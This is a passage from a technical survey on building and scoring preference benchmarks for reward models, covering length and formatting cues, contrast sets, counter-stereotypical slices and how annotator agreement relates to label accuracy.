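A high Hard score can also come from the opposite bias. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy of the 20 leading models in 2024, but it did worse on Easy than on Hard, so it apparently preferred plain answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report a similar reversal in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* after applying a standard length correction, which estimates how much of a reward comes from length and subtracts it. The correction raised one reward model's Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered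 its Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. Normal accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and the overall score stayed at 71.3%. The corrected model was no better at finding errors and now favoured the plainer answer.

Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off when they gave some training pairs more weight than others, which raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. A version that set separate targets for each domain gained 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. But the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model beat the 2024 leader by 22 points on Normal and 47 on Hard, so it must be better at judging content. Benchmarks of this kind should report all three accuracies, because a developer who sees only Hard accuracy could mistake a reversed bias for a removed one.

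### Cues that remain after rewriting

Two answers in the same style can still differ in length. In Chat, the detailed plain answers average 406 tokens when rejected and 351 when chosen, and the Markdown versions differ by a similar proportion. A bias toward shorter answers therefore helps a judge somewhat on Normal, and a bias toward longer ones hurts it. The averages don't show how many pairs this affects, but a length probe run separately on each of the nine cells would.

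The cause is probably how the wrong answers were produced. In Math and Code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each question and took one right and one wrong, and the average lengths of the two are within 3% of each other in every style. In Chat, they prompted GPT-4o with many examples of corrupted sentences and had it insert an error into the chosen answer. Sampling ordinary mistakes is therefore the better method when a checker is available. When there is no checker, the builder can apply the 15% rule within each style and regenerate the versions that fail.

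In Safety, the source of an answer can still indicate its label. For the 284 prompts that a model should refuse, GPT-4o wrote the chosen refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. GPT-4o then rewrote both to produce the plainer versions, which may have made their wording more similar. The Markdown versions, however, kept their original styles.

The other 157 Safety prompts are harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The chosen answer helps and the rejected one refuses, so a judge that always preferred refusals would get only 64% of the Safety comparisons right. But Liu and colleagues obtained these refusals by giving GPT-4o overcautious instructions that included a fixed opening sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." If GPT-4o's ordinary refusals use other words, a probe could use that sentence to distinguish wrong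 refusals from right ones.

RM-Bench also leaves some cues uncontrolled. Liu and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation. They also mention stock phrases such as "think step by step" as another possible bias.

### When rewriting changes the content

The token counts suggest that GPT-4o did more than remove markup. When it removed the Markdown from Safety answers, the average chosen answer shrank from 385 to 172 tokens and the average rejected answer from 438 to 183. Asterisks and heading marks are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer. In Code, the same step shortened answers by only about 5%.

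An example from Liu and colleagues confirms that the content changed along with the formatting. The Markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, while the plain version leaves them out and adds that the experiment is "metaphorical and not real". A reward model that prefers the Markdown version may be responding to the fuller explanation.

Rewriting can also make an error easier or harder to find. In a coding example, the task is to round numbers that end in .5 away from zero, and the rejected answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which doesn't do this. The detailed versions wrongly state that it does, while the concise version lists the steps and gives the code without making that claim. A judge can catch the mistake in the detailed versions by checking one sentence, but catching it in the concise version requires knowledge of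 how the function behaves. In other cases, a summary might drop the error, leaving a correct answer labeled "rejected".

Liu and colleagues describe checks on the original answers, but a builder who rewrites answers should check the new versions too. Unit tests and known results make this easy for code and mathematics, but in chat, annotators have to read six answers per prompt instead of two.

Formatting is easier to isolate than length. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then produce plain versions by deleting only the markup. A program confirmed that no markup remained, and a manual check of 50 random pairs found that the information was intact. They used the pairs to find internal features of reward models that respond to Markdown. Switching those features off raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across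 six models. Since the pairs differed only in markup, formatting probably accounts for some of the failures on Hard.

Length can't be removed in the same way, because every sentence carries some content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate training pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity, but a dataset builder would still have to check whether the longer version says anything new.

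### When length should count

These controls are based on the assumption that length should not decide the label. Bu and colleagues challenge that assumption with an experiment on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to open questions. They divided the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer, and compared four reward models built on the same language model. The last column of the table averages the accuracies on the two groups as if the groups were the same size.

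| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures where the longer answer won | Failures where the shorter answer won | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| ODIN, length head discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

Balancing the training pairs more than doubled the model's errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but removed many of its errors on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If both kinds of pair counted equally, the balanced model would score one point higher than the ordinary one, so its lower score on the actual test set depends on how often people preferred the longer answer there.

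Bu and colleagues' own reward model is better evidence that length matters for some prompts and not others. It keeps a separate length score and uses the prompt to decide how much weight to give it:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

The adaptive model scores highest with either weighting. The paper also reports that the correlation between length and human ratings differs among online forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. But with two other language models, the adaptive model scored below an ordinary reward model, at 63.3% against 64.5% with Llama-3-8B and 62.9% against 63.3% with Vicuna-13B. The drop from balancing was more consistent, at 3.6 and 5.7 points.

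Bu and colleagues also trained language models with these rewards. Answers averaged 125 tokens with the balanced reward model and 261 with the ordinary one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the answers of the model trained with balanced rewards in 25% of comparisons and those of the other model in 45%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers, but a model that writes half as much can also leave out things readers need.

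Suppressing length can also have less visible effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither of these last two changes occurred without the penalty. A benchmark that controlled only length would not have revealed either change.

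### Choosing a control

Rewriting suits benchmarks whose labels mean "correct" and "incorrect". Making a wrong answer longer does not make it correct, so a good judge should prefer the correct version in all nine cells. The method fails when nobody can reliably check the rewritten answers.

Rewriting answers to control their length may invalidate existing preference labels. If an annotator preferred an answer because it explained more, a two-sentence summary removes the reason for the choice, and the builder would have to collect new labels for the rewritten pairs. Selecting pairs that already match in length and formatting avoids this because the annotators judge the answers that the benchmark will contain. Matching works best when the builder can easily generate many answers and filter them before labelling. Asking every system for the same approximate length would leave more pairs to choose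 from, but the answers would be less typical of what the systems normally write. With a fixed collection of labelled pairs, it is usually better to keep them all and report results for the matched pairs separately.

If a benchmark is meant to predict which answers people will prefer in ordinary use, its builder should leave answer lengths as they are, but still report the score of a rule that always picks the longer answer alongside the judges' scores. To test whether the annotators' preference for length is reasonable, the builder can have someone who hasn't seen the answers sort the prompts, before labelling, into those that need a full explanation and those that need only a fact or a single line. If the longer answer wins mostly on the first group, the annotators are probably responding to what the prompt needs. If it wins just as often on the second group, they may be rewarding length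 itself, and the builder should match answer lengths on those prompts.

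## Collecting and reporting pairs where the cue points the wrong way

Matching answer lengths removes length as a cue. A dataset builder can instead keep the length differences and use counter-stereotypical pairs, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. If the longer answer usually wins, these are the pairs that the shorter answer won, and a judge that always picks the longer one gets all of them wrong.

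The builder can collect more pairs where the cue points the wrong way, which makes the cue less useful and changes every judge's score. Alternatively, the builder can leave the benchmark unchanged and report accuracy on these pairs separately. Both practices go by the same name.

### Balanced images and contrast sets

Researchers collected similar pairs earlier for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. In the VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the image and tended to ask about things in it.

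Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tried to pair every question with a second image that changed the answer. Crowd workers saw the question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became the label.

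A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. When Goyal and colleagues tested such a model on the balanced data, its score fell from 48.2 to 41.4. The score of the best model that also used the image fell from 60.4 to 54.2, which suggests it had also relied partly on the wording. The balance was incomplete, since workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and for about 9% the new answer was the same as the old one.

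In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to ten datasets, most of them text only. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test item, usually with a different correct label from the original. In one item, the claim is that schools should require uniforms, and the argument against it is that uniforms emphasise social divisions. If the claim is changed to say that schools should ban uniforms, the same argument supports it, so no cue in the argument's wording can predict both labels.

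To build contrast sets, a dataset's authors first list the abilities they want to test, then sample test items and edit them by hand. They don't check the edits against a model, because edits chosen to fool one model would reflect that model's weaknesses. For many datasets, one person produced roughly 1,000 items in about a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original test sets. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. A model with low consistency has learned the wrong rule, but a model with high consistency may have too, because contrast sets include only a few of the possible edits.

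### Collecting more counter-stereotypical pairs

A preference benchmark can use the same design by keeping both answers and changing the prompt so that the other answer becomes the better one. Suppose one answer explains why the sky is blue in three paragraphs and the other in one sentence. The long answer is better for a student who asks for a full explanation, and the short one for someone who asks for a single sentence. A judge that ignores the prompt makes the same choice both times and gets exactly one right, whether it relies on length, formatting, source or any combination of them. The method works only where the prompt can change which answer is better, so it doesn't help when one answer is worse because of a wrong calculation.

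The edits can introduce new cues. If every new prompt contains the words "in one line", a judge can learn to pick the shorter answer whenever it sees them. *Competency Problems* derives that edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and most associations between single words and labels disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the associations remained. An editor who turns a bad review into a good one replaces "fails" with "hilarious", so each word still appears with its usual label. The derivation assumes that features change independently, which is unrealistic for language, so the paper treats the result as a guideline.

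Builders who don't want to edit answers can search for natural examples. With an automatic checker, they can sample answers until they have a short correct one and a long incorrect one for each prompt. With human labels, they learn which pairs contradict the cue only after paying for the labels. If the cue is right on 75% of pairs, a set of 1,000 has 750 pairs that follow the cue and 250 that contradict it. To balance the set, builders need another 500 pairs that contradict the cue, so they must label about 2,000 more and leave out the 1,500 that follow it. They can reduce the cost by choosing prompts on which the cue often fails, such as requests for a single fact, but this changes the mix of prompts.

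### Reporting them as a slice

Reporting a slice costs almost nothing once the labels exist, but the order of the steps matters:

1. Write the cue as a rule that gives a prediction for each pair, such as "the answer with more characters wins", and decide what counts as a tie.
2. Fix each prediction without using that pair's label. The length rule needs no data, but a source prior or a fitted probe has to come from other data, such as the other folds.
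3. Compare the predictions with the labels, and sort the pairs into those where the cue agrees with the label, those where it contradicts it, and ties.
4. Report each judge's accuracy and the number of pairs for each part, along with the score on the full set.

If a builder skips the second step, a pair's own label can help decide whether the pair enters the slice. For example, a pair whose source appears nowhere else would almost never count as counter-stereotypical. Yang and colleagues avoided this on EmoPrefer by computing the source prior from the other folds.

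### Current uses

Shinoda and colleagues split their RewardBench test set separately by each of five cues. Their "biased" subset contains the pairs in which the chosen answer has more of the cue, and their "unbiased" subset contains those in which it has less. The table gives accuracy for two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM.

| Feature | FsfairX, chosen has more | FsfairX, chosen has less | GRM, chosen has more | GRM, chosen has less |
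|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1 | 77.9 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| Paragraphs | 93.2 | 75.6 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Words shared with the prompt | 79.5 | 82.5 | 92.2 | 89.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 | 71.1 | 94.3 | 85.6 |
| Bold text | 94.0 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

The two models have similar overall accuracies, 86.7% and 89.0%, but FsfairX does 17 points worse when the shorter answer is right, while GRM does about equally well either way. The bold-text figures are much less reliable. On pairs where the chosen answer has less bold text, every model and correction tested scored either 66.67% or 100%, as one would expect if there were only three such pairs. Reports should therefore give the number of pairs in each slice alongside its score.

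Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) created counter-stereotypical pairs by rewriting answers. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and starts with 500 human-labelled pairs for each. For seven of the biases, including length, attractive formatting and a confident tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash weakened the feature in the chosen answer and added it to the rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the human label. This left 291 to 397 pairs for each of the seven biases.

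The filter should remove pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer was better, and some pairs whose original human label was wrong. It also discards pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark may understate the bias of judges with similar weaknesses.

Zhou and colleagues measure how often a rewrite spoils a correct judgement:

bias sensitivity rate = judgements that were right before and wrong after / judgements that were right before

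Two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%, a difference that ordinary accuracy would have hidden. However, the rate doesn't count wrong judgements that became correct. The model with the lower rate, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, lost 288 correct judgements and gained 243, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Much of its 11.4% may therefore reflect unstable judgements instead of a consistent bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, lost 1,087 and gained 118, which is much clearer evidence that the added features misled it.

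Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used seven of these subsets to test a method for correcting reward models. The method adjusts a model's final scoring layer so that its scores depend less on features such as length, confidence and flattery. The researchers also built a test, Arena-StyleConflict, from votes on Chatbot Arena. They took English, single-turn conversations without code in which the user clearly preferred one answer, then sampled 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown.

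Before correction, five reward models averaged 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, well below chance. The version of the method that combines several corrections raised that average to 50.8% and the JudgeBiasBench average from 67.0% to 73.9%. The Arena answers were not rewritten, so they contain no damage from editing. But each vote is one user's choice, and the selection rule makes mistaken votes more common among the selected pairs.

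### How label errors collect in the slice

A pair can enter the slice because either the cue or the label is wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, the cue points to the truly better answer in 750 of them, and annotators mislabel 10% of pairs at random.

| | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with label | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| Cue contradicts label | 225 | 75 | 300 |

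The cue contradicts the label in 30% of pairs, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. A perfect judge would therefore score 75% on those pairs, compared with 96% on the others. A reader could take the 21-point gap as a sign that the judge relies on the cue, even though it doesn't.

If the cue is truly right with probability q and annotators mislabel a share e of pairs, the share of wrong labels in the slice is

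qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e))

The stronger the cue, the larger the share of wrong labels in the slice where the cue points the wrong way. If 10% of all labels are wrong, 14% of the labels in the slice are wrong when the cue is right 60% of the time, and half are wrong when it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, a perfect judge would score 50% on the slice, the same as guessing.

Balancing the benchmark also raises its share of wrong labels, from 10% to about 14%. Keeping all 300 pairs that contradict the cue and a random 300 of the other 700 leaves about 86 wrong labels among the 600 pairs, with 75 from the first group and about 11 from the second.

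These figures assume that labelling errors are independent of the cue. If hurried annotators wrongly pick the longer answer, most of their errors fall among the pairs where cue and label agree, and the slice contains fewer errors than the formula suggests. A builder can check this by having careful annotators relabel a random sample from both the slice and the remaining pairs. Relabelling only the slice would overstate how often the cue is right. In the example, it would move 75 mislabelled pairs out of the slice but leave the 25 errors among the remaining pairs, so the cue would appear to be right 77.5% of the time instead of 75%.

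### How reversing the cue can look like good judgement

A judge can also score well on the slice by always choosing the answer the cue disfavours. The table compares three judges on the same 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Cue contradicts label (300) | Cue agrees with label (700) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| Always follows the cue | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Always reverses the cue | 100% | 0% | 30% |

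On only the pairs where the cue points the wrong way, the judge that reverses the cue scores higher than the perfect judge. The problem shows up in its score on the full set, as it did for the audio-visual content head in the EmoPrefer audit. For the same reason, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard setting should be reported with accuracy on its Easy setting.

Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, and the main results of Liu, Miao and colleagues include no matching set of pairs that the longer answer won. The 18-point gain therefore shows that the corrected models favour long, formatted answers less than before, but not that they judge content better. The researchers limited the risk of reversing the bias by choosing the strength of each correction so that accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs fell by no more than a fixed amount. Testing on another 1,000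 Arena pairs with the same difference in style, but won by the longer answer, would show how much the correction reduced accuracy on similar material. For JudgeBiasBench, the equivalent would be to add the feature to the chosen answer and remove it from the rejected one.

### Cues that predict the label only together

Even a set with equal numbers of pairs for and against a cue can contain a shortcut that uses the cue. Suppose wrong solutions in mathematics tend to ramble, while in chat the fuller answer usually wins:

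| Prompts | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 40 |
| Chat | 40 | 10 |

The longer answer wins 50 of the 100 pairs, so a length probe scores 50%. The subject of the prompt is the same for both answers, so it can't predict the winner alone. But choosing the shorter answer in mathematics and the longer one in chat picks the winner in 80 pairs. A logistic regression with separate terms for length and subject would miss this rule unless it also had a term that multiplies the two. To remove the shortcut, the builder has to balance length within each subject.

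Which answer leads on each of several cues can also predict the chosen answer when no single cue does, though this takes at least three cues if there are no ties. Suppose the cues are length, number of headings and number of exclamation marks. In a quarter of pairs the chosen answer leads on all three, and in the rest it leads on exactly one, which is equally often each of the three. Each cue then favours the chosen answer half the time, yet the answer that leads on an odd number of cues always wins. Real data is unlikely to be this regular, but it could contain weaker patterns of this kind that no check on a single cue would detect.

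### Whether balance is a sensible goal

*Competency Problems* sets balance on every single feature as the standard for language-understanding data, and also shows why builders will rarely reach it. Suppose that, when an item has some feature and one of two labels, its author discards it with probability r and writes another. Among the items with that feature, the other label then has probability

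1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, this is 52.6%. The paper tests such an imbalance with

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of items with the feature. For 52.6%, z is about 0.5 with 100 items, which could easily be chance, and 5.3 with 10,000, which could not. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect, and gives models more examples to learn it from, without reducing it. Small benchmarks have the opposite problem. With 400 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a cue only if it is right on more than about 54% of them.

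Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single features leaves some shortcuts in the data, while balancing every combination of features also removes what the model should learn. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases and would then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this but leave nothing to learn, because the meaning of a text also depends on its combination of words. They leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

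They also point out that as builders remove the items that current models solve easily, larger models learn subtler patterns in the rest. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense test filtered in this way, scores rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. Balancing also removes some useful correlations. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift, and a model should assume so unless the text suggests otherwise.

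Most of this argument is about training data. A model doesn't have to learn from a test set what to assume about gifts, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets. The builder of a preference benchmark also isn't trying to remove every correlation. When length is uninformative, a judge can still use the facts and reasoning in the answers. The objection does apply when length is part of quality, because balancing then penalises a judge for a reasonable preference.

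Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise, and later work on specific cues supports this. Ravuru and Srivastava used edits to identify cues that BERT and RoBERTa relied on, then built training groups in which each cue appeared equally often with every label. Debiasing with these groups raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a language-inference test designed to expose reliance on overlapping words. The same treatment did not help on sentiment data, where their tests had found no cue that the models relied on.

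## Collecting labels from several annotators

Balancing and slicing a benchmark both rely on its labels, and wrong labels are concentrated in the pairs where a cue favors the worse response. Having several people label each pair removes many of these errors if the annotators make them independently, but not the errors they share. Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees can even increase the proportion of labels that reflect a shared habit.

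### Who labelled EmoPrefer, and how often

Lian and colleagues collected EmoPrefer's three label sets in different ways. For V1, three annotators compared two descriptions of each of 1,368 videos, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The team kept the 574 pairs on which all three agreed. V2 has 2,096 pairs with one annotator each. For the challenge's test set, they hired five annotators and randomly assigned three of them to each of 1,000 pairs. They kept the 380 pairs with a consensus, then dropped one tie, which left 379.

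The published descriptions are inconsistent about whether "consensus" means a majority or unanimity. A figure caption for V1 mentions majority voting, and a table in the challenge paper labels both V1 and the test set "Major". But even three people choosing at random among three options would produce a majority for 78% of pairs, and these sets kept only 42% and 38%, so both must have required unanimity. Dataset builders should state the rule and publish the individual votes, because the rule affects both the labels and the mix of pairs.

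The V1 annotators were master's students in the team's laboratory who worked on emotion recognition. To qualify, they had to correctly name the emotion in at least 9 of 12 clips on which eight outside annotators had agreed. Someone who is right on 60% of such clips would pass about 23% of the time. The test was also easier than the real task, since naming a clear emotion doesn't require weighing two long descriptions. A better test would use pairs like those in the benchmark, including some in which the worse description is longer or more polished.

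Builders can also check annotators during the work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) collected human ratings of how similar two responses were, and it repeated some pairs in reverse order and included pairs of identical responses. Repeats are especially useful when each pair has only one annotator, as in V2, because they give some indication of how noisy the labels are. Repeating pairs in reverse order would also help explain why the first description won 61.5% of V2's untied pairs. The annotators may have favoured whatever they read first, or the better sources may have appeared first more often.

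### Whether to allow ties

On V1, two annotators agreed on average on 69.31% of pairs when Lian and colleagues left out ties, and on 59.23% when they included them. If each annotator independently called a tie on only 8% of pairs, agreement would fall by about as much, from 69% to 59%, and the share of pairs with three votes for the same description would fall from 54% to 42%. In V1, 41% of candidates had three such votes and were kept.

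The unanimity rule also removed almost every tie. Only 11 of V1's 574 pairs are ties, compared with 471 of 2,096 in V2, so V1 rarely tests a judge on two equally good descriptions.

People differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared items for aesthetic quality. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

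If several annotators label each pair, the dataset builder can require them to choose, because a pair with no clear winner will tend to split the votes. The builder can also ask whether each preference is slight or clear. With only one annotator, a forced choice on an evenly matched pair looks the same as a real preference, so a tie option is safer.

### From agreement to accuracy

Builders can observe how often annotators agree with each other, but not how often they are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats these as separate quantities, and getting from one to the other takes assumptions. Suppose there are two options, one answer is truly better, every annotator is right with the same probability p on every pair, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

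agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 69.31% gives p = 0.81. The table shows what different labelling rules would then produce.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels that are right | Votes per kept pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 100% | 81% | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 91% | 3.0 |
| Two out of two agree | 69% | 95% | 2.9 |
| Three out of three agree | 54% | 99% | 5.6 |

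Collecting the votes one at a time saves money. If the first two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority, so a majority label needs only 2.3 votes on average. Under the unanimity rule, the builder can drop a pair as soon as two votes conflict, which reduces the average to 5.0 votes per kept pair. V1 collected all three votes on every candidate and allowed ties, so it used 7.1 votes per kept pair.

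If new pairs are cheap and errors are independent, single labels on many pairs are better for ranking judges than consensus labels on fewer pairs. A label with accuracy p multiplies the real gap between two judges by 2p − 1, so a gap of 10 points appears as about 6 points on single labels and almost 10 on unanimous ones. But V1's 4,104 votes could have provided single labels for 4,104 pairs instead of unanimous labels for about 738. Measured in standard errors, the gap between the judges would be about 1.5 times as large on the bigger, noisier set. Consensus labels are better for interpreting the score itself, inspecting individual mistakes or reporting results on small subsets.

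### Why agreement is not a ceiling for judges

Under these assumptions, a perfect judge would match a single annotator's label 81% of the time, but two annotators would match each other only 69% of the time because both make errors.

Lian and colleagues nevertheless call 69.31% the upper bound of human agreement and observe that even the best model, with a WAF of 67.21, falls short of it. But 69.31% is the annotators' agreement across all the candidate pairs, and they scored the models on the unanimous pairs, where all three annotators match the label. Agreement across all the pairs can't limit a judge's score on that subset. The challenge entry scored 91.30 on the unanimous test set, well above 69.31.

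Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake with majority labels in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. The best model reached 65.68%, and they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. By the arithmetic above, a perfect judge would match the majority label 92% of the time. The votes also imply that the average expert matched it about 86% of the time, since all three did on the 57.8% of pairs with unanimous votes and two of three did on the rest. That figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote helped decide the label, but it leaves the model much more room to improve than 71.4%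 does.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one feature, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average F1 against them was 0.67. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and predicted it consistently. It could still exceed the annotators' agreement when the annotators had different thresholds, but not when they relied heavily on a second feature that was not available to the model. Agreement and model performance did rise together across the simulations, which may be why people treat agreement as a limit on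 model performance.

The 81% figure assumes that every pair is equally hard. If instead everyone agreed on 39% of pairs and voted at random on the other 61%, agreement would still be 69%, but no judge could match single labels more than 69% of the time. If annotators vote independently, the best possible score on single labels lies between 69% and 81%, so the agreement rate is a lower bound on that score. In the random-vote case, three random votes would have happened to match on 28% of the unanimous pairs, and the best possible score on unanimous labels would be 86%, not 99%.

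The builder can't tell the two cases apart by counting unanimous pairs, because with three votes and two options, 69% agreement always means that 54% of pairs are unanimous. The builder can instead ask a fourth person to label a sample of the split pairs. The fourth vote should match the earlier majority about 69% of the time if all pairs are equally hard, but only half the time if the split pairs are toss-ups.

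### When annotators follow the same cue

The assumption that annotators judge independently is more doubtful. Suppose all three annotators pick the longer answer on 20% of pairs and judge the other 80% independently, with 81% accuracy. They will agree on every pair in the first group but on only 54% of the second. Of every 100 pairs, keeping the unanimous ones leaves 20 from the first group and 43 from the second, so the share decided by length rises from 20% to 32%. Requiring five matching votes instead of three would raise it to 42%.

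If the longer answer is better in half of the pairs that annotators decide by length, unanimity still raises label accuracy from 75% to 83%. But a dataset builder who assumed that annotators make errors independently would expect accuracy close to 99%. High agreement would also make the dataset look more reliable than it is, because shared habits raise agreement just as shared judgements do.

The labels in EmoPrefer's unanimous set, V1, are easy to predict from cues. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, the length probe scored 79.7 WAF on them, compared with 56.1 on V2's single-annotator labels. The unanimity rule may not be the cause. V1 has only two sources, so length can't be separated from source, and the source that usually wins may simply describe emotions better. The individual votes on all 1,368 candidates would help show whether the rule contributed. If that source won much less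 often in those votes than the 80% it won among the unanimous pairs, the rule strengthened the cue.

Some evidence suggests that people agree more easily on form than on content. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated how similar two responses were in form and in meaning. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. These were similarity ratings, not preferences, but if preferences behave the same way, selecting pairs that annotators agree on will favour those in which form decided the choice.

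Working conditions might also shift many labels in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing such answers by 15 percentage points in those labels, the average chance rises by 3 points, however many annotators there are. Voting can enlarge this shift. If annotators would otherwise split evenly on a pair, the 3-point shift gives each a 53% chance of choosing the comforting answer, which then wins 54.5% of majority votes among three annotators and 59% of unanimous votes.

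Similar conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If annotators work in groups of n and ρ is the correlation between votes within a group, N annotators are worth

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the authors' example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content. The stress effect is therefore a hypothesis, but builders can test it cheaply if they record who labelled each pair and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for choices that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, once differences in topic and instructions have been taken into account.

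Recruiting annotators from different places and backgrounds makes shared habits less likely, but many people everywhere prefer longer or tidier answers. Running the length and source probes separately on each annotator's votes, the majority labels and the unanimous pairs is a more direct check. If the probes' scores rise as the required level of agreement rises, requiring agreement selects for those cues or for something correlated with them.

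### What a consensus filter discards

Many of the discarded pairs are not labeling mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that keep each annotator's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only slight preferences.

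They then examined samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, and the table lists the most common.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
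| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences between annotators rather than careless labelling. The researchers interpreted the causes themselves, and their agreement with each other was moderate. Still, length was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. Requiring unanimous labels therefore removes many pairs on which annotators want different amounts of detail. The remaining pairs include some where all annotators prefer the same length and some where content matters more than length, so the filter could make length a stronger or a weaker cue.

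Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed more on law than on the arts, with kappa values of 0.50 and 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). At these values, if each answer wins about half the time, a unanimity rule would keep about 63% of the law pairs and 51% of the arts pairs. Filtering can also remove a large share of the whole dataset. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence with four possible labels, all three annotators agreed on only 39% of samples.

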